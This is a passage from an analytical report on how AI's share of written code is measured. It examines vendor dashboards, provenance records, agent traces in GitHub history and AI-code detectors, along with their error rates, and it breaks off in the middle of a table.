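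Other errors lower Cursor's figure. An automatic formatter, which tidies spacing and line breaks, can alter an AI line so that it no longer matches. Cursor can score commits from its command-line tool only on the machine where the developer wrote the code, because the signatures stay there. The count doesn't support workspaces that hold several repositories side by side. A team's percentage may be too high or too low, and the dashboard doesn't show which.

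In *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer reported an AI share of about 80 percent, which their team found "almost unbelievable" next to the shares they had seen for Google and Microsoft. The customer asked how the count treats merges and configuration files, which the documentation doesn't make clear. The company-wide shares for Google and Microsoft follow different rules, so the comparison couldn't have settled much.

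### Errors that a better rule could fix

Several of these faults are ordinary bugs or gaps that engineers could fix without deciding what authorship means. A counter should never credit 96 bytes for a 49-character line. It could format lines the same way before comparing them, so that differences in spacing and quotation marks don't matter. It could also detect when an agent has moved a block of code from elsewhere in the project and keep the original credit, and it could count documentation separately.

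Pasted text is harder to attribute. An editor can detect a paste and, if the text came from one of its own files, identify the source. It usually can't determine whether text copied from a web browser originally came from a model, a colleague or a manual, so a counting rule can at best report that text as of unknown origin.

Better engineering can't settle who wrote a line that both a person and a model edited. If a developer types `total = price * quantity` and an agent changes it to `total = price * quantity * (1 + tax_rate)`, the agent wrote 17 of the finished line's 41 characters.

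| Rule | AI share of the line |
|---|---|
| The last to change the line gets all of it | 100% |
| The first to write the line keeps it | 0% |
| Each party gets the characters it added | 41% |
| Mixed lines go in a category of their own | Not counted for either |

Each rule is workable but wrong for some purposes. Counting characters would give the agent almost no credit for a bug fix that changes `<` to `<=`, though the added character may be the whole value of the change and this rule seems the fairest here. Two tools that apply different rules perfectly will still give different results. The difference matters more as people and agents edit each other's work more often, and matters little when one party wrote nearly everything.

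Windsurf seems to have changed how it counts accepted lines that a developer later edits. In October 2024, Codeium's *The Art of Analytics* (2024) explained that if a developer accepted five lines and changed or deleted three, the AI got credit for only the two untouched lines. Under the later account, which counts bytes, the AI would also keep credit for the unedited part of a changed line.

### Does the percentage at least track change?

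Cognition presents its percentage as "directional" rather than as an exact measure of productivity. If the percentage rises over a period of weeks, Cognition says, the team is getting more value from the tool, and if it falls, less. On this view, most of the errors above do little harm as long as they stay constant, because the trend would still be visible.

The errors changed on 12 June 2025. Until then, the formula left Cascade's edits out of both W and D because Windsurf couldn't track them. That day the company began adding them to W, and by its own account customers' percentages rose "dramatically overnight". Windsurf already had the agent, so counting its work differently gave nobody any extra value.

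The old rule produced figures that were too low, but it also had a worse problem. In the invented example below, a team starts by using only completions and then hands most of its work to the agent.

| | Bytes from completions | Bytes from the agent | Bytes typed | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Later | 10 | 75 | 15 | 40% | 85% |

Under the old rule, the percentage stays the same even though the AI's share of the text has more than doubled, so the metric would not have shown the direction of the largest change in how the team worked.

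The rules of thumb for turning the percentage into productivity also changed. In 2024, when its AI had written 44.6 percent of new code across more than 700,000 individual users, Codeium reported that every 25 points was associated with a 10 percent cut in the time a pull request takes. A team at 40 percent would then finish its pull requests in 16 percent less time, or work about 19 percent faster. Cognition later estimated the productivity gain at about half the percentage. If the new count put the same team at 90 percent, its estimated gain would jump to 45 percent from one day to the next. The later rule may reflect customers with better tools, but Cognition presents it only as what it has "generally heard", and the same conversion can't hold for both the old and new counts.

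A fall in the percentage isn't a reliable sign that the tool has become less useful, either. Cognition says new users tend to have higher percentages because they spend their first weeks trying out the agent, and that the percentage then settles. If a lower percentage meant less value, people would be getting less value from the tool as they learned to use it. A burst of documentation or a few toy projects can also raise the percentage.

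The defence does hold for one team doing similar work under one version of the rule. Cognition published the date of its change, so a customer can treat the figures before and after it as separate series. Even then, the percentage barely moves near the top of the scale. If a team at 95 percent doubles its AI output while typing the same amount, its figure rises only to about 97 percent.

Cursor appears to have revised its past figures. The customer on its forum remembered a share of 18 percent for October 2025 and later saw about 40 percent for the same month. Cursor replied that it had refined the calculation over time, and that different filters could also change the result. Recalculating old months under a new rule makes a trend easier to follow because it avoids a jump when the rule changes, but anyone who had quoted the 18 percent could no longer cite the dashboard for it.

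Windsurf's staff have also used the percentage as an absolute figure. In Anthropic's case study of the company, Windsurf's Jeff Wang says that at companies that install the editor, "nearly half of all new committed code is written by our AI." The editor has no access to code that people write in other programs, so it can't measure the AI's share of all committed code. Readers also couldn't tell from the quote that the number is useful only for comparing one month with another.

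### Recording who wrote each line

A vendor's count covers only its own AI, and most of the detail behind it is available only in the vendor's dashboard. Newer tools are designed to store the origin of each line alongside the code. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, began when its developer tried to find out how much of his own code came from AI. Cursor and Claude Code reported how many lines they had inserted, but the totals were never close to GitHub's count of the lines he had added.

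Git AI relies on coding agents to report their own edits rather than trying to recognise a model's style. Just before an agent changes a file, Git AI takes a snapshot and attributes any changes since the previous snapshot to a human. Just after the edit, it takes another and attributes the difference to the agent. When the developer commits, the tool combines the snapshots into a list of line ranges, such as lines 1 to 8 from one agent session and line 9 from another. It stores this list, the agent, the model and a link to the session in a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without altering it.

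The link to the session may be more useful than the line count, because the session includes the developer's instructions and corrections. These give some evidence of contribution as well as authorship. But sessions are stored outside Git, so an outsider who can read the note may not be able to read the conversation.

Merging makes the record harder to keep. Notes belong to particular commits, and squashing or rearranging commits creates new ones that have no notes. Git AI usually rewrites the notes when this happens. It still loses the record when someone renames a file with Git's own command or rewrites a repository's history in bulk, and it needs extra set-up to preserve the record when a team squashes commits through GitHub's website. Reformatting code doesn't change who gets credit for it, so Git AI avoids one of Cursor's known errors.

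This scheme labels code "Human" by default, much as Cursor's labels it "Other." If a developer pastes in a chatbot's answer between two snapshots, or uses an agent that Git AI doesn't support, it counts the code as the person's. Git AI supported three coding tools in version 1.0 and has since expanded to a dozen that run on the developer's machine and several that run in the cloud, so this error has probably shrunk for code from agents, though it remains for code pasted from a chatbot.

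Agent Trace is a shared format for such records and doesn't come with its own tool. Cursor published it as a draft in January 2026, and Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* notes that the format's README also lists Cognition and Google's coding agent Jules. In Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a record names a file and ranges of lines within it. It can also include the model, a link to the conversation, and a hash, a short code computed from the text that helps a program find the lines again after they move. Each range can be labeled human, AI, mixed or unknown.

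The last two labels improve on a forced choice between human and AI, because a tool can mark the source of pasted code as unknown. But "mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, and the format has no standard field for how much each contributed. A line in which the agent changed one character can get the same label as one it almost entirely rewrote.

Much of the rest of the format is optional or undecided. Line numbers in a record refer to one particular version of the code, but the format doesn't require the record to identify that version. It leaves storage to each tool and has no rule yet for merges or rewritten history, which took much of Git AI's effort. Its sample records use the version number "0.1.0", but its own check rejects that number and accepts "1.0". In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's guide to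 new technology, reported early interest from teams and rated the format as something to assess. The format was still at version 0.1.0 in November.

A provenance record doesn't prove to an outsider that its contents are true. Developers can switch off the reporting, which makes the agent's lines look human-written, or keep the notes on their own machines. These problems are minor within a team that wants to know where its code came from, but become serious when a company or a developer has something to gain from the answer.

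*Same mission, bigger stage* (Four Signals, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to help show that its Codex agent is worth the money. OpenAI now owns a tool that counts the output of its own agent and its competitors' agents. Git AI's code is open, so outsiders can at least read the rule it applies and test it. O'Connell had to test Windsurf and Cursor from the outside.

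## Traces of AI use in public repositories

Millions of projects publish their full Git history on GitHub and similar sites, and many coding agents leave traces in it. Anyone can count these traces, whereas outsiders can't repeat most of the counts that companies and toolmakers publish, because the code and logs behind them are private. A count of traces depends on which ones each tool leaves and whether developers keep them.

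### What each tool leaves behind

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sorts agents into four types by the traces they leave: a bot account, text in the commit message, a suffix on the author's name, or little more than a configuration file. Agents that work through pull requests often also leave a branch name or a label, and some developers mention the AI use in a code comment.

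| Trace | What it looks like | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent is the commit's named author | GitHub's Copilot agent, Cognition's Devin, Google's Jules |
| Text in the commit message | A co-author trailer, or a line such as "Generated by Replit" | Claude Code, the online coding service Replit |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" after the developer's own name | Aider, an open-source agent |
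| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursorrules`, `copilot-instructions.md` | Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot |
| Branch name or label | A branch whose name begins with "codex/" | OpenAI's Codex |
| Comment in the code | A note that ChatGPT wrote a function | The developer, by choice |

Code completion in an editor normally leaves none of these traces. A configuration file, which holds settings or written instructions for an agent, shows that somebody set up the tool, perhaps only to try it. In data up to April 2026, Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, and 63.6 percent of them also had at least one commit with Claude's mark. In the other projects, developers may have stopped using Claude or may use it without leaving marks. An `AGENTS.md` file doesn't identify the tool, since dozens of agents now read it.

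Codex leaves most of its traces in pull requests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login and that fewer than 2 percent carry any marker. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues describe rough searches of GitHub they ran in October 2025. They got about 2.1 million matches for branch names beginning with "codex/" but only 305 for commits naming Codex's e-mail address. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with about 2.7 million commits naming Anthropic's no-reply address and 20,700 matches for its branch name.

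*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2026) notes that users can replace Claude Code's signature with any text and switch off Cursor's trailer. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases, so a jump in Copilot trailers could come from a software update rather than a change in how people work.

Merging can remove an agent's mark. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) explains that when a developer squashes a pull request, the trailers from the original commits may survive or disappear, depending on how the new message is composed. Git also records a committer, the account that put the change into the history, separately from the author, but this field is little help in identifying agents. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), 4,693 of 5,291 commits had GitHub's web account as committer, and none had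 an agent.

Marks of AI use can also be false. Git doesn't check who an author is, so anyone can add a trailer naming an AI tool. Other errors are accidental. When Khosravani and Mockus checked 16 commits that matched on the author name "Claude", only 4 were the agent's, because Claude is also a person's name.

### The thirtyfold undercount

Khosravani and Mockus carried out the largest search for these marks. They used snapshots of World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. In the October 2025 snapshot, they found 28,154 commits whose author was Claude Code's own account. When they also searched commit messages for Claude's trailer or its "Generated with" line, the total rose to 850,157, about thirty times the first count. Searching by author misses most of these commits because Claude Code usually signs with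 a trailer instead.

Khosravani and Mockus conclude that estimates from any single signal are too low by at least this factor, but their numbers support this only for some signals. The two searches had 21,971 commits in common, so the message search alone must have found about 844,000, or more than 99 percent of the total. A study of Claude Code that relied on bot accounts would therefore have been badly wrong, while one that relied on trailers would have found almost as many commits as both searches combined. The best signal also differs from tool to tool. Aider had 4 configuration files in the December 2024 snapshot, but the suffix on authors' names led to 355 developers and 25,215 commits.

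The combined searches also produce false positives. Khosravani and Mockus labelled 495 results by hand. Every bot-account match in their samples was correct, but message matches were correct only 75 percent of the time in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5 percent in the April 2026 one. These rates combine several tools, and a trailer with Anthropic's address is probably more reliable than the average pattern. Even if a quarter of the 850,157 commits were false positives, about 640,000 would remain, more than twenty times the bot-account figure.

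Apart from such errors, the combined count is a lower bound. It includes only commits that at least one search caught, and no independent list exists to show how many were missed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which uses similar markers, lists three things they miss: edits made inside the editor, tools nobody thought to look for, and squashed commits. The searches also miss AI-assisted work when developers turn the signature off or commit by hand.

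The census lists Cursor with zero commits, largely because of the pattern it searched for. Khosravani and Mockus guessed that Cursor might add a suffix to authors' names, and they found no matches. In the same month as their snapshot, Robbes and colleagues' GitHub search returned about 40,700 commits containing the e-mail address of Cursor's agent, which the census didn't look for.

### Commits and pull requests show different agents

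Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit data with AIDev, a separate dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the commits run to the autumn of 2025, so the two datasets cover slightly different periods.

| Agent | Pull requests | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
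| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex appears to have done nearly all the agent work on GitHub when measured by pull requests, but it barely shows up in commits. The commit data identified only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where Codex had opened a pull request. The pull request data missed 79 percent of the repositories where commits showed Claude Code. Devin is the main exception to this mismatch, with 3,657 repositories in both datasets.

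Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to workflow. Codex and Cursor run in the cloud and submit pull requests that developers squash, which erases the agent's name from the history. Squashing can't fully explain the gap for Codex, which rarely puts its name on its commits to begin with.

Pull requests and commits also give different pictures of what agents do. Devin is identifiable in both, so the two can be compared for a single tool. Among the Devin pull requests and commits whose titles or messages named a type of change, new features made up 45 percent of the pull requests but 21 percent of the commits. Bug fixes made up 27 percent of the pull requests and 46 percent of the commits. The samples come from different repositories, but a difference that large suggests that studies using sound data can reach opposite conclusions about whether agents mostly build features or mostly fix bugs.

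### How many projects use agents

A researcher can count the projects that show any trace of AI use, rather than individual commits. One surviving trace is enough to include a project, so a few missing commit trailers affect the count less.

*Agentic Much?* searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of AI use in February 2026. Each project had at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and had been active recently. The search found agent files in 12,861 of them. Another 2,606 showed no such files but named one in the list of files that Git should leave out of the repository, which also counted as a trace. A further 12,951 had traces only in their commits or pull requests. In total, 28,418 projects, or 22.20 percent, had at least one trace.

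The study's high estimate, 28.66 percent, also tries to include projects that use AI but leave no trace of it. Only 61 percent of the projects with agent files, visible or ignored, also had marked commits. If a search of commits also finds 61 percent of the projects that use AI but have no agent files, the 12,951 it found imply a total of about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files gives 36,687, or 28.66 percent of the sample.

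That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Some projects with agent files may have stopped using the agent, or never started, in which case the search finds more than 61 percent of real users and the estimate is too high. But developers who keep their agent files out of the repository may be more likely to switch off signatures, which would make the estimate too low. The 22.20 percent figure is better supported. In hand checks of almost 1,200 files, commits and pull requests, the researchers found only nine clear errors and a few dozen borderline cases.

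Neither figure is a share of code. Many of these projects also showed only light visible use. Among projects with agent files, at least one marked commit and at least ten commits since adopting an agent, only 24 percent had marks on more than a fifth of their commits.

A few months later, the same team applied its method to 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*). They estimated that 71.83 to 76.15 percent of these projects used agents, more than twice the rate among the older projects, which had reached 26.46 to 32.89 percent when measured again in April 2026.

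The three-quarters figure applies to the sampled projects, not to all new software. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is much easier with an agent, and Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may favour projects that use agents. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents. One developer had 110 repositories with agent traces, more than Microsoft created in the same period.

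Even so, Robbes and colleagues suspect that they missed a great deal of agent use. Commits with no agent's mark added a median of 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people had begun to write nearly three times as much per commit, and think that many of these commits are unmarked agent work.

Some of the increase could be due to the projects being young, since a young project is mostly new code, which tends to come in larger commits than repairs do. But the median size of commits with an agent's mark grew much less, from 30 lines to 42. If the projects' youth had enlarged both kinds of commit by the same proportion, the median unmarked commit would have been about 14 lines. The suspicion therefore looks well founded, although we can't tell from the medians how many commits are involved.

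Some developers also prevent or remove these marks. *Agentic Much?* describes developers who gave Claude Code lengthy instructions not to sign its commits, and others who set up an automatic job to delete the labels that Codex adds. Some newer agents may not sign their commits at all.

### Code that developers have labelled

These searches find little use of chat services, which can't sign commits. Public evidence of their use comes mainly from comments in which developers credit the tool. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for six words such as "by" and "using" followed by the name of an AI tool, and got 82,413 hits. After they removed duplicates, text files, languages their analysis software couldn't read and very small files, 10,387 remained, of which 92 percent credited ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe think such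 comments cover only a fraction of the AI-assisted code on GitHub.

At Indiana University, Mao and colleagues extended the search to 11 tools and to the end of 2025. With the earlier study's filters, they had 44,616 candidate files. Many were false leads, because a comment such as "use ChatGPT" may describe a program that sends questions to ChatGPT, or credit it with a piece of text that the program displays. Mao and colleagues sorted the files in stages:

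- Fixed rules looked for phrases such as "generated by" and checked that they referred to code. This accepted 8,268 files.
- A language model judged cases that the rules couldn't settle, and accepted another 10,932.
- People decided the rest by hand and accepted 683.

Removing duplicates left 19,816 files. A manual check of 100 accepted and 100 rejected files found that the rules were right about 88 of the acceptances and 95 of the rejections. For the language model, the figures were 85 and 93. If the samples are typical, about 17,000 of the 19,816 files have comments attributing code to AI, and one file in seven or eight was included wrongly. A search for a few phrases would have been far less reliable.

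Mao and colleagues consider purely AI-written code "difficult if not impossible" to isolate, so they searched the labelled files for code that was likely to be AI-generated. They used each comment's position to decide which code it referred to. A comment just above a function usually covers that function, and one at the top of a file covers the whole file. When they checked the results by hand, they agreed with those for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

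Those checks compare the code with the comment, so they can't establish how the code was written. Suppose a developer pastes in a function from ChatGPT, adds a comment crediting ChatGPT, and rewrites half of the function over the next hour. The function still passes the check because the comment hasn't changed.

Comments and agents' signatures also identify different kinds of work. Mao and colleagues found that commits with labelled AI code were smaller than comparable human commits, while *Agentic Much?* found that commits with an agent's mark were larger. Both findings can be right, because pasting in one function from a chat makes a small change and giving an agent a whole task makes a large one. Claims about typical AI-written commits therefore depend on which traces the researcher used to find them.

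### From presence to share

Reliable marks show that a tool was used in a project at least a certain number of times. It is much harder to determine how much of the work the tool did, even for a single marked commit.

Khosravani and Mockus tried to distinguish commits that an agent wrote from commits that carry an agent's trailer but were written by a person. Of 146 commits that their message search had correctly identified, they judged that an agent wrote 139 and a person wrote 7. The sample covers several tools, and they warn that the proportion may differ among Claude Code's 850,157 commits. The commit history also contains little evidence of who wrote the code, since it omits any corrections made before the commit. Khosravani and Mockus recommend treating all such commits as "agent-touched", which is a sensible limit on what to infer from the marks.

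Some errors hide agents' work, but squashing commits can cause a study to overstate it. If an agent wrote one of ten commits in a pull request and a developer squashes them into one, *Agentic Much?* has to count the combined commit as AI-assisted. A study can therefore miss many of the commits that agents worked on and still attribute too many lines to agents in the commits it finds.

Some repositories have a known history, so the marks can be checked against it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to write out a proof from quantum computing theory in the proof-checking language Lean. Language models generated all 2,778 of its commits. Agent-named accounts made 464 of them, and another 324 had an agent's trailer. A search for marks would therefore have found only 28.4 percent of the commits and made the project look mostly human.

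This happened because, early in the project, the agents ran on people's own computers and used the Git name already set there. The team gave them accounts and trailers only later. A chart of marked commits over time would therefore make it look as if the agents had joined late and then taken over, although they had written everything from the start. The same thing could be happening on a larger scale wherever tools have begun to mark their commits.

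When an agent signs its work consistently, the record is far more complete, but it still doesn't measure the finished product. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) looked at the repository of the C compiler that Anthropic's parallel agents built. GitHub listed Claude as the top contributor, with 3,957 commits and nearly 500,000 added lines. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, so most of the added lines must have been replaced later or belonged to something other than the compiler.

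Missing marks also make it harder to compare AI-written code with human code. Liu and colleagues collected 302,600 commits with explicit signs of AI, but chose not to compare them with unmarked commits because they couldn't be sure that people had written those. Horikawa and colleagues did make such a comparison, and they explicitly define their "human" commits as ones with no recognised sign of AI.

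They also describe a dispute over whether AI had written commits that carried no agent's signature. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and said that AI had supplied only autocompletion. The maintainer closed the request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the decision. A study based on signatures would count those commits as human. The Git history doesn't show who was right, and apart from the contributor's word, the main remaining evidence is the text of the code and commit messages.

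## Telling AI-written code from human code by its text

A classifier is a program trained to guess from the text of code whether a person or a model wrote it. It doesn't need a signature, so it could in principle help with disputes like the one over the media player and find AI code that developers left unmarked.

Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI code. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the code is, since models choose likely words and symbols more consistently than people do. One of these, DetectCodeGPT, inserts random spaces and line breaks and measures how much less predictable the code becomes. The drop tends to be larger for AI code than for human code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied DetectCodeGPT to eight well-known projects.

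Code is harder to classify than prose. The rules of a programming language shrink the statistical differences that detectors rely on, as Djire (2026) explains in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*. For example, a person and a model will both probably write `for order in orders:` to go through a list of orders in Python. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024) found in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* that the existing detectors all did poorly on code. Their own best classifier reached an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100. F1 combines how often a label is correct when it is applied with how many of the items that should get the label do get it.

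### Building a classifier from matched pairs

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used a classifier to estimate how much of the Python code on GitHub came from AI. They worked with functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, and built the classifier in four steps:

1. They collected functions written in 2018, before capable coding models existed, and added human-written ones from later test sets because programming style changes over time.
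2. One language model described each function in English, including its inputs and outputs.
3. A second model wrote a new function from the description alone.
4. They trained a neural network on 80 percent of the examples to tell human functions from AI ones, and tested it on the rest.

Pairing the functions matters because if the human examples were mostly about websites and the AI ones mostly about sorting numbers, the network could get a high score by learning to recognise the topic.

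On the test functions, the classifier had an ROC AUC of 0.964, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen AI function a higher score than a randomly chosen human one about 96 percent of the time. Its error rate also depends on the cut-off, the score above which it labels code as AI. If the scores for human and AI code follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.964 allows a cut-off that labels about 90 percent of each kind correctly.

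That is a good result for code from the same source as the training examples. But all the AI examples came from three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini), and no developer had edited them. The test is therefore little evidence of how well detection works on code from other companies' models, or on functions that a person and a model wrote together.

Daniotti and colleagues then applied the classifier to 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024, counting only those in which a commit had changed more than 80 percent of the lines. They estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1 percent of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States, 24.3 percent in Germany and 11.7 percent in China. They also compared each developer's activity across quarters and found that using AI for 30 percent of their code was associated with 2.4 percent more commits.

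The link between the detected share of AI-written code and output is a correlation. A developer who starts a large new project may both commit more and use AI more often, and Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their design isn't the best one for identifying causes. They did check whether false alarms could produce the link by repeating the analysis on code from before 2022, when nearly every detection should have been false, and found no significant link.

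*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the version published in *Science*, revised the US share to 29 percent and the gain in output to 3.6 percent. The share hardly changed between the versions while the gain grew by half, so the gain is probably more sensitive to the choice of data and method. The published version also found no significant benefit for early-career developers, even though they used AI for more of their code. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an announcement from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study.

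The announcement's title describes the result as a share of "new software code", but the study measured Python functions in public repositories. The abstract in *Science*, published online in January 2026, says that AI "currently" writes 29 percent, but the data stop around the end of 2024, before Claude Code existed. The figure is useful for measuring how far completion and chat had spread by then, but it is a poor guide to how much code AI writes now.

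### How errors change the estimated share

A classifier can miss AI code or flag human code as AI, and an estimate of the AI share has to allow for both errors. Its sensitivity is the fraction of AI code it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of human code it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of AI-written functions and 90 percent of human-written ones, and AI wrote 300 of 1,000 functions. The classifier flags 270 of those 300, along with 70 of the 700 human functions, so the estimated AI share is 34 percent when the true share is 30. If AI wrote only 50 of the functions, the classifier flags 45 of them and 95 human ones, and the estimate is 14 percent when the true share is 5. The error is larger when AI code is rare because there is more human code to flag by mistake.

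If the two rates are known, it is easy to work back to the true share. With q as the share flagged and p as the true share:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a flagged share of 34 percent, this gives (0.34 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8, or 30 percent. Daniotti and colleagues used an equivalent formula for all their estimates and took the error rates from their own labelled examples.

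The correction fails when the error rates change. Suppose newer models write more human-looking code, and sensitivity drops to 60 percent without anyone noticing. The last column below shows the result of applying the correction with the old rates.

| True AI share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged | Flags that are right | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 34% | 79% | 30% |
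| 5% | 90% | 90% | 14% | 32% | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 90% | 25% | 72% | 19% |

In the last row, the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the raw count. The flagged share fell from 34 to 25 percent because the classifier had become worse at recognising AI-written code, but a researcher could easily conclude that developers were using less AI.

The correction also doesn't make the verdict on a single piece of code reliable. When the true share is 5 percent, the corrected total is exactly right, but two out of three flagged functions are human work. A maintainer who rejected flagged contributions would usually be rejecting code that people wrote themselves.

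Daniotti and colleagues' corrected estimate of the AI-written share for the US in 2020 was about zero, as it should have been, which supports the false-alarm rate they used. No similar check exists for sensitivity, because nobody knows which functions from 2024 AI wrote. If the classifier recognises OpenAI's models best, it will understate AI use wherever developers prefer other models, which could explain part of the gap between countries.

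### Estimates that fail a check

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer classifier estimate that runs to the middle of 2025. Wang, Yu and colleagues combined several detectors and applied them to GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. The share of files flagged as AI-generated ranged from 25 percent for Java to 45 percent for TypeScript.

Their test results show that those percentages are weak evidence. On an even mix of human and AI files, the combined detector was right 71.8 percent of the time. It caught 72.2 percent of the AI files, and 71.6 percent of the files it flagged were AI-written, so it must also have flagged about 29 percent of the human files. Correcting for these errors lowers the TypeScript figure from 45 to 39 percent and the Java figure to an impossible minus 7 percent.

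A negative share is impossible, so the detector must behave differently on real Java projects than it did in the test. A difference was likely, because the human files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010 and models wrote the AI files for 165 invented tasks. Wang and colleagues also report that the AI share for languages such as C++ and Java peaked in the third quarter of 2022 and then fell to about 19 percent in early 2023. They attribute the fall to developers' caution. But ChatGPT came out between those two dates, and AI is unlikely to have written less code just after that release than just before it. A change in the detector's false alarm rate is a more plausible explanation.

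Ji and colleagues got even stranger results when they ran DetectCodeGPT on a snapshot of each project from every October between 2021 and 2025. In go-github, a project maintained by Google, the detector flagged 82 percent of the code as AI-written in the 2021 snapshot and 70 percent in the 2025 snapshot. In Guava, another Google project, the share fell from 57 to 38 percent.

Ji and colleagues warn against taking these figures at face value, which would mean that AI wrote most of go-github before ChatGPT existed and that its share then declined as the models improved. They suggest that the detector misclassifies repetitive human code as AI code. About 62 percent of the flagged go-github code they sampled consisted of tests, which tend to repeat the same pattern. They treat the early years as a baseline and look at changes from it. Even the changes are hard to interpret, since a fall could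 come from less repetitive human code or from AI code that the detector no longer flags.

I would therefore not replace the estimate of 29 or 30 percent with either of these. The marks that agents leave are better evidence for 2026. Based on these marks, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* attributes to AI 17.2 percent of the pull requests submitted to its sample of repositories in the second quarter. This count misses unmarked work.

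### Unfamiliar code

Djire calls the limited time a detector stays useful its half-life. He tested three detectors on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and solutions from seven AI tools. DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, a classifier trained on ChatGPT's code, labelled almost everything as AI. Their accuracy was 50 percent because half of each test was AI code, but their F1 score for recognising human code was zero.

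The test shows that the two detectors fail on new material, but it doesn't show that newer models made them outdated. The seven tools that generated the code, including ChatGPT and Code Llama, are old, and GPTSniffer failed even on ChatGPT's code. A change in the kind of program may have been enough to make it fail.

Djire also asked general-purpose language models to judge who wrote the code. GPT-5-mini did far better than the dedicated detectors, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.95 for human code. When he told it to consider the code's vocabulary and purpose first, its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.40. These numbers are rough because there were only 18 human solutions, but a method whose accuracy changes this much with the prompt is a weak basis for an accusation.

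Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unfamiliar code on a much larger scale in *AICD Bench*, a benchmark of 2 million samples in nine programming languages, with AI code from 77 models. In one task, they trained detectors on Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithm puzzles, then tested them on code in other languages or of other kinds, such as research code and general-purpose software. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human code and AI code, where 1 is perfect.

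| Code in the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Familiar languages, familiar kind of program | 0.63 |
| New languages, familiar kind of program | 0.42 |
| Familiar languages, new kinds of program | 0.20 |
| New languages, new kinds of program | 0.21 |

Every detector that Orel, Azizov and colleagues trained scored worse on the full test than random guessing, which scored about 0.46. The purpose of the code affected detection more than its programming language did. A puzzle solution is short and has few comments, while research code often contains long explanations, so a detector can mistake the conventions of one field for signs of AI authorship. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, did best when told to reason step by step, but scored only 0.62 on a sample of the test.

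All the detectors misclassified some of the same human samples as AI, but they never all misclassified the same AI sample. The researchers found no obvious machine-like features in those human samples, but the samples did differ from the human code in the training set. People who write in an unusual style or work in a field missing from the training data are therefore at particular risk of being falsely accused.

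Detectors do much better when they are trained on more varied code. In *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a detector trained only on general-purpose software scored 99 out of 100 on that kind of code but 54 on competition puzzles. After training on all three kinds of code in the collection, the same design averaged 95. But that training covered every kind of code in the test, and nobody can do the same for all the software on GitHub.

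Broad training data may include recent code that is labelled as human but was written by AI. To reduce this problem, the Droid team dropped the 7 percent of human samples about which an earlier version of the detector was least certain. This removes some mislabelled code, but probably also some unusual human code, which detectors need to learn about. Using only old code avoids the contamination, but the detector may then learn to tell old code from new instead of human code from AI code.

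### Mixed and disguised code

A detector that can only label code "human" or "AI" has no correct label for a function that a person and a model wrote together. Another AICD Bench task uses four labels: human, AI, mixed (human code that a model completed or rewrote), and AI code made to look human. The best detector had a macro-F1 of 0.62 across the four. The table shows how it labelled each kind of code.

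| True origin | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Labelled mixed | Labelled disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
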